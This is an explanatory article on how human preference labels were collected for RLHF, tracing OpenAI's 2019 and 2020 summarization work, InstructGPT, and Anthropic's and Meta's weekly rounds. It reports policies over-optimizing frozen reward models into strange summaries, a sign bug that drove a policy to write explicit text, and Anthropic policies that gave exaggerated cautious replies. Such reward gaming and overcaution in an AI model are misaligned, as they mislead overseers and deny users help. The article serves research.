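The team had expected to depend on online collection, so it asked for fast turnaround on every label, including those for the offline runs. The offline runs didn't need that speed, so their labelers could have taken weeks, and Scale could have had them check each other's answers before anyone trained a reward model.

The online and offline runs used the same labeling process, so any difference between the policies was more likely to come from how fresh the samples were than from how careful the labelers were. Online collection may have been at a slight disadvantage, because its test questions, unlike the offline ones, became recognisable over time.

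Offline collection allows slower and more careful labeling, but the offline labels in this experiment were as hurried as the online ones. The 64% and 65% therefore compare fresh, hurried labels with old, hurried ones, whereas a developer choosing between the two methods could have the offline labels made carefully. Old but careful labels might have matched or beaten the fresh ones, especially if the extra checking had stopped labelers from rewarding copies. The authors planned to relax the latency requirement in later work.

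### Bugs in a system that never stops

The online system was also hard to build. A single distributed program had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy, and a bug in any part could ruin the whole run. With separate programs, the team could have developed and tested each one individually.

Debugging the machine learning was just as awkward. When a policy performs badly, the cause might be poor labels, a reward model that learned the wrong criteria, or PPO settings that make training unstable. In an online run, each of these affects the others. A weak policy changes what labelers see, and their answers change the next reward model. To find a fault, the team often had to work offline, for instance by training a reward model on its own, and then return to the online system until the next problem appeared.

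A code change reversed the sign of the reward in the sentiment task, and nobody noticed for an entire run. The policy therefore trained towards whatever labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy continued to write natural language. Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

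The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. The suggestion suits online collection, where labelers read the policy's outputs throughout the run and may be the first to notice a problem. The labelers could not have corrected this one through their ordinary answers, because with the sign reversed, each rejection of an explicit passage would have taught the policy to write more such passages.

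### The case for batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had limited their results and that online collection had made the problem worse. They proposed batched collection as a compromise, in which people would first label samples from the starting model, then samples from each newly trained policy.

Most of the advantages come from giving each batch more time. A company like Scale could finish checking its workers before it returned any labels, and the researchers could read a sample of the answers and correct the instructions if labelers had adopted a shortcut. Such a check might well have caught the preference for copying before any policy learned from it. Separating the stages would also simplify the software. If a reward model turned out badly, the team could retrain it on the same labels without running PPO or paying for new labels.

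Under the proposal, labelers still eventually judge what the trained policy writes, which is the main strength of the online system. Earlier comparisons would also remain useful. Human labels are expensive, so the collection will stay small enough that retraining the reward model from scratch on all of it after each batch takes little compute.

Batches would also give developers more choice about what to ask. People's answers train only the reward model, through ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Active learning methods, which choose the examples to label, already exist for this kind of training. Ziegler and colleagues note that any of these methods designed for batches would work here, with the policy's outputs as the pool to choose from. Developers could pick the outputs whose predicted reward is least certain, or those least like what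 labelers have already seen.

The change would be smaller than it sounds, because even the online system kept its reward model frozen between retrainings. A run of two million episodes used 20 reward models, so each scored an average of 100,000 episodes. A batched project would use fewer reward models and train the policy for longer against each. The policy would then have more training in which to exploit a reward model's mistakes before labelers saw the results. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments had failed this way.

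The team did not test batched collection, though it cited a 2016 dialogue experiment by Jiwei Li and colleagues that reached similar conclusions. In 2020, Stiennon, Ziegler and several of their co-authors tried batched collection on the same Reddit posts.

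## Summarization in 2020: large batches and slower, checked labels

Stiennon and colleagues reused the Reddit posts from the 2019 project, with larger models, a new group of labelers and no half-hour deadline. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in large batches and kept the reward model fixed while each policy trained. Reddit users had written reference summaries of their own posts, and labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to these 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the reference summaries, the figure was 43%.

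The team moved to batches to get better labels. It also changed how it worked with labelers, the instructions it gave them and the models it started from, so it is hard to tell how much the batches contributed.

### What the labelers had time to do

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They hired a few people to do the same task, discussed the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

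Before each comparison, labelers also read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they understood. If a summary of a post about a borrowed car includes "he won't give it back", a reader who hasn't seen the post won't know who "he" is or what "it" refers to. Writing the interpretation first exposes such gaps, which are easy to miss after reading the post. Labelers then opened the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded both their preference and their confidence in it.

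Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The team compared the answers to find labelers who often disagreed with the others, and showed labelers the disagreements so that they could improve. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes in one-on-one video calls. The team dismissed the weakest performers. It paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

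The team also looked for labeler drift, a gradual change in the standards people apply. Most batches included comparisons between the reference summaries and summaries from the supervised model, which was trained to imitate the references. If labelers had chosen the references 55% of the time in one batch and 70% in a later one, for example, their standards would probably have changed. The rate stayed the same, within noise. The check covered only one kind of comparison, though, so the team could have missed labelers becoming stricter or more lenient about the new policies' summaries.

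An online system could also have used hourly pay and a chat room, but the batches allowed time to notice a disagreement, discuss it and correct a labeler's habits.

### How far labelers and researchers agreed

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) on pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the kind of comparison that researchers had labeled most. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4) on such pairs. The team estimates that labelers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time (±3) across the whole training set.

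These figures are not directly comparable with the agreement rates from 2019. In 2020, labelers chose between two summaries instead of four, so two people guessing at random would agree half the time rather than a quarter. Four options also give people more chances to disagree when summaries are close in quality. The 2020 figures exclude comparisons in which either person expressed indifference.

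It is safer to compare labelers with researchers within each project. In the 2019 agreement table, researchers agreed with labelers on 38% of Reddit questions and with each other on 61%. In 2020 the gap had disappeared. A rough correction for chance, where 0 is random agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, shows the same change. Labelers and researchers scored about 17 in 2019 and 54 in 2020, while researchers scored about 48 and 46 with each other. The task seems to have stayed about as hard, but labelers' judgments came much closer to the researchers'.

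Agreement also depended on which summaries people compared. It was about 85% when the most proficient labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a reference, and about 65% when the least proficient ones compared two varied samples from a single PPO policy. Researchers also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the second kind of comparison. People find samples from the current policy hardest to tell apart, so a fresh label may be less reliable than an old one, though more relevant.

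Where the team had enough repeated labels for the same comparison, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Collecting three labels takes three times as much labor, so the team usually collected one per comparison to maximize throughput.

Discarding doubtful labels did not help either. Removing low-confidence answers generally made the reward models less accurate, and excluding labelers with lower agreement brought no gain. Somewhat noisy labels from screened labelers were therefore worth having. Quality control still matters because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but they differ in this from habits that many labelers share, such as choosing copied sentences.

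### Four sets of comparisons

The team trained each new reward model on all the labels it had collected so far. An appendix lists how many comparisons of each kind went into each model, and the totals show how the dataset grew.

| Reward model | New comparisons | Running total | Running total that includes a PPO sample | Main new sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 | References, first supervised model |
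| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 | 0 | Newer supervised models, best of 8 |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 | 2,599 (5.5%) | Best of 8 and 63, one PPO policy |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 | 14,680 (22.7%) | Best of 8 to 512, three PPO policies |

The final total is slightly below the 64,832 comparisons in the published dataset. Each row only approximates a round, since its new comparisons may have come from more than one batch.

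"Best of 8" means that the team drew eight summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This acts like a small amount of policy training without the training run, so it is a quick way to show labelers the kind of summary that the reward model scores highly. Keeping the best of 8 gives a KL divergence of about 1.2 from the supervised model, and keeping the best of 512 gives about 5.2. Together, best-of-N and PPO samples appear in about 37% of the final comparisons.

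The process was less orderly than the three-step cycle in the paper's main diagram. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from, and say they picked what seemed best at the time. They collected nearly two thirds of the labels before any PPO policy contributed a summary. The first PPO policy that labelers judged had been trained against the first reward model, even though the second already existed. PPO policies became the focus only in the last set, where they appear in 69% of comparisons. About half of the comparisons in that set are between two summaries from the same PPO policy.

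The team trained each policy against a single fixed reward model, starting from a supervised model instead of the previous policy. The accumulated labels carried over from one round to the next. The team trained the final policies against the fourth reward model and did not use comparisons of those policies' summaries to train a fifth.

### When a policy trains too far against a fixed reward model

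Stiennon and colleagues measured how much summary quality can suffer when the reward model is frozen. They trained policies against the third reward model with different KL penalties, so that some stayed near the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

With light optimization against the reward model, people liked the summaries more, as the model predicted. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

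The paper prints samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model had reached 250. Spread over the 48-token limit, that makes each token about 180 times as likely, on average, as it was under the supervised model. The summaries still give the rough gist of the post, but nearly all are in the same strange style. For a post about a landlord who has not repaired a fridge, the policy wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a string of question marks, a complaint about negative effects, and an insulting demand for change. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics and an unpaid roommate were much the same.

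The reward model had little chance to learn that people dislike this. Only 5.5% of its comparisons included a PPO sample, and all of those samples came from one policy with a KL divergence of 1.8. Because the reward model was frozen, no new labels could correct it during the run.

The reward model's score kept rising after quality began to fall, so the team still needed people to find out how far to train. The published curve covers only the third reward model, so it does not show whether the 12,081 later comparisons with PPO samples let policies train further before quality fell.

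Over-optimization also occurred with ROUGE, a fixed measure of overlap with a human-written summary. When the team used best-of-N sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### What the result cost

The final policies used a moderate KL penalty, with β at 0.05, and ended at KL divergences of 18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The larger policy did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the references, which accounted for some of its advantage, but labelers preferred them to the references about 65% of the time after the team adjusted for length. When labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, this policy got the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

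Training the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, or five days on 64 GPUs. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' time. The paper gives no exact figure, but 2,000 labeler hours would be just under two minutes per comparison, and 5,000 would be about four and a half. The Atari labelers needed about four seconds per comparison.

Because labeling was so expensive, the team did not train a model to imitate careful summaries that labelers could have written in a similar number of hours. The supervised models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users wrote casually for their own posts. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore shows that carefully collected preferences beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not whether they would meet the higher standard of beating imitation of the best summaries the labelers could have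 written.

The labelers who evaluated the policies also appear to have come from the same pool as those whose preferences were used to train them. That was a serious problem in 2019, when labelers and researchers disagreed about what made a good summary. It is less worrying in 2020 because labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time on the main evaluations, about as often as they agreed with each other.

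### Did batching cause the improvement?

The number of labels can't explain the better results, because Ziegler and colleagues had already used up to 60,000 comparisons, and each of theirs involved four summaries. Several other changes could have helped, and the 2019 experiments provide some evidence about two of them.

One difference is the starting model. In 2019 the main policies started from a GPT-2 model that had never trained on reference summaries. The team also ran a version that started from a supervised model, with the same online system and 60,000 labels. On Reddit posts, it copied whole sentences 6% of the time, compared with 71% for the main policy. Starting from a supervised model was therefore enough to remove most of the copying without changing the labeling schedule.

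It did not produce good summaries, though. The researchers judged only 11 of 30 accurate, and labelers preferred the copying policy on 80% of posts. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model could avoid copying but could not paraphrase reliably. The larger 2020 models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, probably made fewer such mistakes.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is a little over three doublings, which would add five or six points if the pattern held across the two projects. The team found that PPO worked better when the value function, which predicts future reward, had its own network instead of sharing one with the policy.

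The best evidence that the new labeling process made a difference is that the labelers' behavior also changed. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time. In 2020, baselines that copied the title or the first two sentences did poorly on the same kind of posts. The baselines differed between the two years, but such a large reversal suggests that labelers were now reading for content.

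On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the references. This time the researchers checked why, looking through 143 comparisons and finding 20 where labelers preferred the copied sentences by three points or more on the seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information missing from the article. The references came from highlights that news sites had written for people who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable. Some of the apparent preference for copied news sentences in 2019 may have been reasonable too.

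These results do not isolate the effect of batching, because the team did not try the new labeling process with an online system or hurried labels in batches. The 2019 offline runs come closest to the second test. They used hurried labels and often produced inaccurate summaries, which suggests that separating labeling from policy training was not enough. They are only a partial test, though, because they had no later rounds.

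Batching probably helped mainly by allowing the extra checks. It is unknown how much it added beyond better labelers, clearer instructions and larger models. The team released its comparisons publicly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the summarization work with open Pythia models of several sizes.

### Why a fixed reward model worked this time

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that people generally need to give feedback while a policy trains. Three years later, a team that Christiano led trained every policy against a fixed reward model, and the final policies produced summaries that beat human-written ones.

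Part of the explanation is that the two fixed reward models had learned from very different data. In the 2017 test, all the clips came from an untrained policy. The final reward model for summarization had already learned from the summaries of earlier policies. One of these policies, trained with the same penalty strength as the final policy of the same size, had ended at a KL divergence of 19 from its starting point, and its summaries appear in 4,677 of the comparisons. The final policy ended at 18. Similar divergences don't guarantee similar writing, but the two policies started from the same supervised model and trained against closely related reward models, so labelers had probably already judged much of the kind of writing that the final policy produced.

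Mixed sources can't be the whole explanation, because light optimization against the third reward model also worked, and that model was trained on very few PPO samples. A varied training history also did not stop new policies from badly exploiting some of the frozen Atari reward models that Ibarz and colleagues tested.

Starting from a pretrained model, which the Atari policies of 2017 did not do, probably mattered more, because a policy did not have to move far from the supervised model to become good. A KL divergence of 18 over 48 tokens means that the tokens the policy generates are, on average, only about 1.5 times as likely as they were under the supervised model. Labelers also saw good summaries in the early comparisons that the policy could not yet produce. Half of the third reward model's comparisons included a reference written by a person.

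The reward model also benefited from pretraining, which helped it apply what it learned to unfamiliar material. Without any training on news comparisons, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of news summaries, almost the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. Its weaknesses included a bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the new version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for human judges. But the policy's 48-token limit restricted how much it could exploit that bias.

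A policy that gets better at a game also reaches new screens, which the reward model's comparisons may not cover. A summarization policy receives the same kinds of posts however well it writes, so only its summaries become unfamiliar to the reward model.

The KL penalty kept those outputs from changing too much, and the strange summaries at a divergence of 250 show why some limit was necessary. But the 2019 policies also had a KL penalty, including the offline policy with the inaccurate summaries. Stopping training early may have been another way to limit the change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that the penalty and early stopping had much the same effect on true quality, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Either limit is useful only if there is a good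 policy close to the starting one, as there was with the pretrained model.

The contribution of the mixed samples is harder to judge. A direct test would have been to train one reward model on the final dataset and another on the same number of comparisons without any PPO or best-of-N samples, then train a policy against each and have labelers compare the policies' summaries. The team recorded what went into each reward model, but successive versions also differed in the number of labels, the training settings and the data cleaning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the mixed samples.

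## InstructGPT in 2022: comparisons gathered mostly before policy training

OpenAI next applied the 2020 method to almost any request a user might make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 to follow written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and most of their comparisons were between outputs of models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

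Labelers first wrote example answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the team trained supervised policies to imitate them. The team then trained a reward model and ran PPO as in 2020, except that labelers ranked several outputs for each prompt instead of comparing two.

### Which policies the labelers judged

Ouyang and colleagues write that the reward model and PPO steps "can be iterated continuously", with labelers comparing outputs from the best policy so far, but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. They don't give the PPO share or the number of rounds, and their appendices have no breakdown like the one for the 2020 summarization project.

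The team must have repeated the steps at least once, because labelers could judge PPO outputs only after the team had trained a PPO policy against an earlier reward model. Ryan Lowe, one of the paper's authors, says in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that labelers also saw outputs from more than one model for the same prompt.

The final runs all used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained for one pass over the full set of training comparisons. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, so the policy answered each of about 31,000 prompts roughly eight times, and the reward model received no new human judgements during a run. The project was therefore batched, with an unknown number of rounds, but each final run was offline. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made repeated rounds much more prominent in their method.

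### Prompts, labelers and hours

OpenAI needed a working model before it could collect the prompts it wanted, because people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, and OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT model on demonstrations for them. It deployed this model in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Users then tried the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, and their prompts went into the later datasets.

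| Dataset | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from users | Validation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 1,653 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 17,887 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 16,185 |

The PPO prompts needed no human labels. Users wrote 80% of the training prompts for the rankings, so labelers must have ranked outputs for those prompts between the January 2021 deployment and January 2022, when OpenAI announced the results.

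That is nearly all one can establish about the schedule. Ouyang and colleagues do not report when they sent each batch to labelers, how long labelers took to return it, how many minutes a ranking took or how many days a PPO run lasted. A screenshot of the labeling interface shows a timer, so they could probably have measured the labelers' time, but they give no averages.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives a total of about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Divided among 40 people, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. If labelers had spent all of that time on the 51,094 prompts in the ranking dataset, they would have averaged about 23 minutes per prompt. The true average must be lower, because they also wrote the demonstrations.

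### Ranking up to nine outputs at once

Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the team says it did this to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36.

Ranking several outputs together saves time because the labeler reads each text only once. Suppose a labeler needs one minute to understand a prompt and one minute to judge each output. A single pair takes three minutes and yields one comparison. Four outputs take five minutes, or 50 seconds per comparison, and nine take ten minutes, or about 17 seconds per comparison. The labelers in 2019 also saw four outputs at a time, but they only chose the best, which left the other three unranked.

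In practice, the saving is smaller than these figures. Sorting nine outputs takes more thought than choosing between two. Before ranking, the InstructGPT labelers also had to rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

The 36 comparisons also contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C, so the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28. There are 362,880 ways to order nine outputs, so a ranking without ties contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 yes-or-no answers. That is still far more than the three answers a labeler would give by comparing pairs for the same ten minutes.

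Ranking raises throughput but also latency. In the example, a labeler takes three minutes to compare a pair of responses and ten to rank nine. The extra seven minutes would matter little to a project that waits for a whole batch anyway, but would add staleness or idle time to an online run.

### Training on overlapping comparisons

Comparisons from one ranking are correlated because they share a prompt, a labeler and a small set of outputs. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output appears in eight of the 36 pairs. A labeler who overlooks a factual error in one output may therefore get several comparisons wrong, and one who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the 36 wrong.

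The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if they were independent. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned details of the training examples that did not help it score new ones. It already tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and shuffling scattered each output's pairs across the dataset, so one pass could update the model on the same text up to eight times.

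Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. For each prompt, the reward model minimises

loss = −[2/(K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other))

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, and the fraction in front turns it into an average, so a prompt with nine outputs counts as much as a prompt with four, even though it supplies six times as many pairs. The reward model scores each output once and reuses those scores for all the pairs, which saves computation. Each update used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The team encouraged labelers to mark ties when two outputs seemed similar in quality, and dropped the tied pairs from training.

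With this change, the reward model no longer overfitted in a single pass over the data, and it predicted labelers' choices on validation prompts much better. Grouping can't correct a labeler's mistakes, though, and the team collected only one labeler's judgment for most comparisons to save money.

The dataset sizes count prompts, so they understate the number of comparisons. Not accounting for ties, the 33,207 training prompts would give about 199,000 pairs if every ranking had four outputs and about 1.2 million if every ranking had nine. The 2020 project collected about 65,000 comparisons. But the number of prompts is probably a better measure of how much independent human judgement the reward model received, and the two projects were much closer on that measure.

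The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, hired from the same sources but without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). The paper doesn't show that the two groups judged equally difficult outputs, so the difference isn't good evidence that screening made labelers less consistent. The reward model's accuracy was close to the training labelers' rate of agreement. In a test that divided the labelers into five groups, it predicted the choices of groups it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of a group it had not seen 69.6% of the time.

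### Why batches suited the project

Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why they collected comparisons in batches, so the advantages for this project have to be inferred. They say they followed the 2019 and 2020 projects, and the 2020 project had already moved to batches. They do explain that they had labelers rank many outputs to save time, and that they kept the team small to make it easier to communicate closely with contractors who worked on the task full-time.

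InstructGPT's questions took longer to judge. About 46% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing and 11% for brainstorming, so there was often no source text to check an answer against. Labelers had to work out what the user wanted, then weigh helpfulness against accuracy and possible harm. Reading time alone would probably not have ruled out online collection. The average prompt in the ranking data had 199 tokens, and labelers' own answers to users' prompts averaged 88. A prompt and nine answers of those lengths come to about 750 words, which take about three minutes to read. The models' answers could be longer, up to 1,000 tokens each.

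Labelers will probably need more time to judge outputs as models take on harder work. In the Arize interview, Long Ouyang gives the example of a code review written by a model. A contractor might need a very long time to decide whether the review is good, or might not be able to tell.

Working hours are another reason to collect rankings in batches. If each ranking took ten minutes, 40 people working at the same time would finish 240 an hour and need about three and a half 40-hour weeks for the 33,207 training prompts. An online run using the same rankings would have to last that long, and either pause at night or continue without new labels. With batches, the contractors could work normal hours without holding up a run.

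As in 2020, batches also gave the researchers time to work with labelers, and they rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. But when instructions change, earlier comparisons can go out of date even if the policy hasn't changed. During training data collection, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared about these most. The reward model had therefore learned from judgements made to a somewhat different standard from the one used in the evaluations.

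Lambert expects buyers of preference data to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling what they want. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether they discarded or relabeled any of their early comparisons.

The team also prepared the users' prompts by removing near-duplicates, limiting each user to 200 prompts and filtering out personal information. This is easier with a stored collection than with prompts arriving during a training run. But an online system could also have drawn on stored prompts, as the PPO runs did, so this is a weak argument against online labeling. The rounds of labeling are more strongly connected to product releases, because users only began sending large numbers of instructions once they had a model that could follow them. A new release could therefore give labelers new kinds of prompts as well as new outputs to judge.

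### The preference result

Labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behavior.

InstructGPT's results against the 175-billion-parameter supervised policy are a better test of the value of the comparisons, because that policy had learned from demonstrations but not from rankings. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time (±2). The second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, ranked the models similarly, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

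As in the summarization project, a good starting point probably helped keep older comparisons useful. Lowe told Arize that rankings help little when all the outputs are bad, and that demonstrations are better for making large changes in behavior. The policies still had to stay fairly close to that starting point. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, labelers rated the outputs poorly.

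The InstructGPT models that OpenAI made the default for its customers in January 2022 were updated versions of those in the paper. OpenAI trained them on the same human feedback with a slightly different method, without first waiting for labelers to judge more outputs.

The results show that batched comparisons were enough to produce a policy that labelers strongly preferred to GPT-3, but not that batching was the best choice. The team varied the KL penalty, the learning rate, the batch size and other training settings, but did not compare batched with online collection or vary the number of rounds, so fresher comparisons might have produced a better policy. It is also unclear whether comparisons from the supervised policies alone would have been enough, because the reward model's training data included some PPO outputs.

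## Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta both collected human preferences in weekly batches. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had labelers talk to the new policies. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model, and trained five successive RLHF versions of it. Both teams wanted labelers to judge the latest policies, and neither paused a training run to wait for labels.

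### Comparisons made in conversation

Anthropic's labelers chatted with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. A labeler wrote a message, read two responses, picked one and continued the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, labelers asked for help with any text-based work and chose the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response.

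Anthropic generated responses while labelers were chatting, because each response in a conversation depends on what the labeler has just written. OpenAI, by contrast, could prepare summaries of Reddit posts in advance and send labelers a large batch. Anthropic's samples never sat in a queue, so the latency of a label was little more than the time a labeler took to read two responses and choose. Anthropic then used the label only at the next retraining, which could be a week away.

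Conversation adds a second kind of distribution shift. A prompt in a chat includes the model's own earlier responses, so the prompts change as the policy changes.

This shift was large. During training, Anthropic's policy wrote only the final response in a conversation that earlier models had produced, but when labelers later compared versions of the policy, those versions wrote every response. The reward model predicted much larger gains than the labelers' choices showed, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gap to this difference in conversations. New rounds can reduce this problem as well, because the team took many of its training prompts from labelers' conversations with the models.

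### Why high scores became unreliable

The team wanted fresh comparisons because its reward models became less reliable as scores rose. Checking this with labelers would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers also looked for the problem in comparisons they already had. They split these in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored the outputs with the other. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used to train the policies gave higher average scores.

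By then the policy was exploiting errors specific to one reward model. The test can miss errors that both models share. Such errors are quite likely because both halves of the data came from the same pool of labelers and the same earlier models.

The team also found that accuracy fell on pairs where both responses scored above a threshold as that threshold rose. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons of good responses would address only the shortage of data, but the team believed this shortage was why high scores were unreliable.

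Anthropic's policies were also freer than OpenAI's to move towards those high scores. The team set the strength of the KL penalty at 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the average deduction from the score was usually less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter summarization policy of 2020 ended with a deduction of about 0.9. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty might be unnecessary. Because the penalty was so weak, the policy could move further from its starting point, and the reward model had to be accurate over a wider range of outputs.

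### A new set of policies each week

Bai and colleagues called their remedy "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could and had labelers talk to it to collect new comparisons. They then mixed these with the old comparisons, trained new reward models from scratch on the mixture, and trained new policies from scratch against those reward models. They repeated the process with the new policies.

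Despite the name, Anthropic's method is close to the batched collection that OpenAI's team had proposed in 2019, with rounds of about a week. Unlike in OpenAI's 2019 system, new labels never changed the reward during a run, even when labelers were judging a snapshot (a copy of the policy saved partway through) from that run. Training therefore didn't depend on human feedback from minute to minute.

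Waiting for labels also delayed the researchers very little, because they ran most of their experiments and evaluations on the earlier comparisons while labelers worked on the new ones.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so if labelers had talked only to the newest policy, they might often have been comparing two similar responses. The team therefore deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and from different rounds. When the two responses came from different snapshots, the labeler's choice also showed which snapshot's response they preferred, so the team could track its progress using comparisons it was already collecting.

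### What the new comparisons added

Anthropic's comparisons used responses from three kinds of model. The first was a language model trained to respond as if it had just read a set of example conversations (context distillation). The second used an early reward model to choose the best of several responses, usually 16 (rejection sampling, or best-of-N sampling). The third was the series of RLHF policies from the weekly rounds.

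| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model (base) | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies (online) | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The 22,000 online comparisons, spread over five weeks, came to about 4,400 a week, so each round added less than 5% to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons the team already had. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula relating reward model accuracy to the amount of helpfulness data. By that formula, adding 22,000 comparisons of the same kind, a 23% increase, would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If the online comparisons made a substantial difference, it was probably because of which responses they covered. The final reward model gave the online responses the highest scores overall, followed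 by those from rejection sampling.

The accuracies in the last column all come from the final reward model, so they do not mean that the reward models got worse each week. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline from 74% to 67% as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The final reward model was also trained on fewer comparisons from the RLHF policies than from either of the other sources, which may account for some of the difference.

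The harmlessness data shows that more rounds don't always help. Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, where new comparisons should be most useful. But labelers in this task chose the more harmful response to continue each conversation, so the comparisons contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, especially after the first exchange. Collecting more comparisons the same way would not have supplied those examples. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have labelers choose the best response in future.

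### The experiment at equal data size

Labelers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones trained without online data. That comparison was not entirely fair, because the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two new policies for helpfulness only, with identical settings. They trained the first policy's reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and the second's on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy.

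This is good evidence that a fixed number of comparisons is more useful when some of them involve better responses. It is weaker evidence for the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixed data came from rejection sampling, and the team could have collected those comparisons without training a policy. A third policy, trained on 22,000 base comparisons and 22,000 from rejection sampling, would have helped to show what the online data added.

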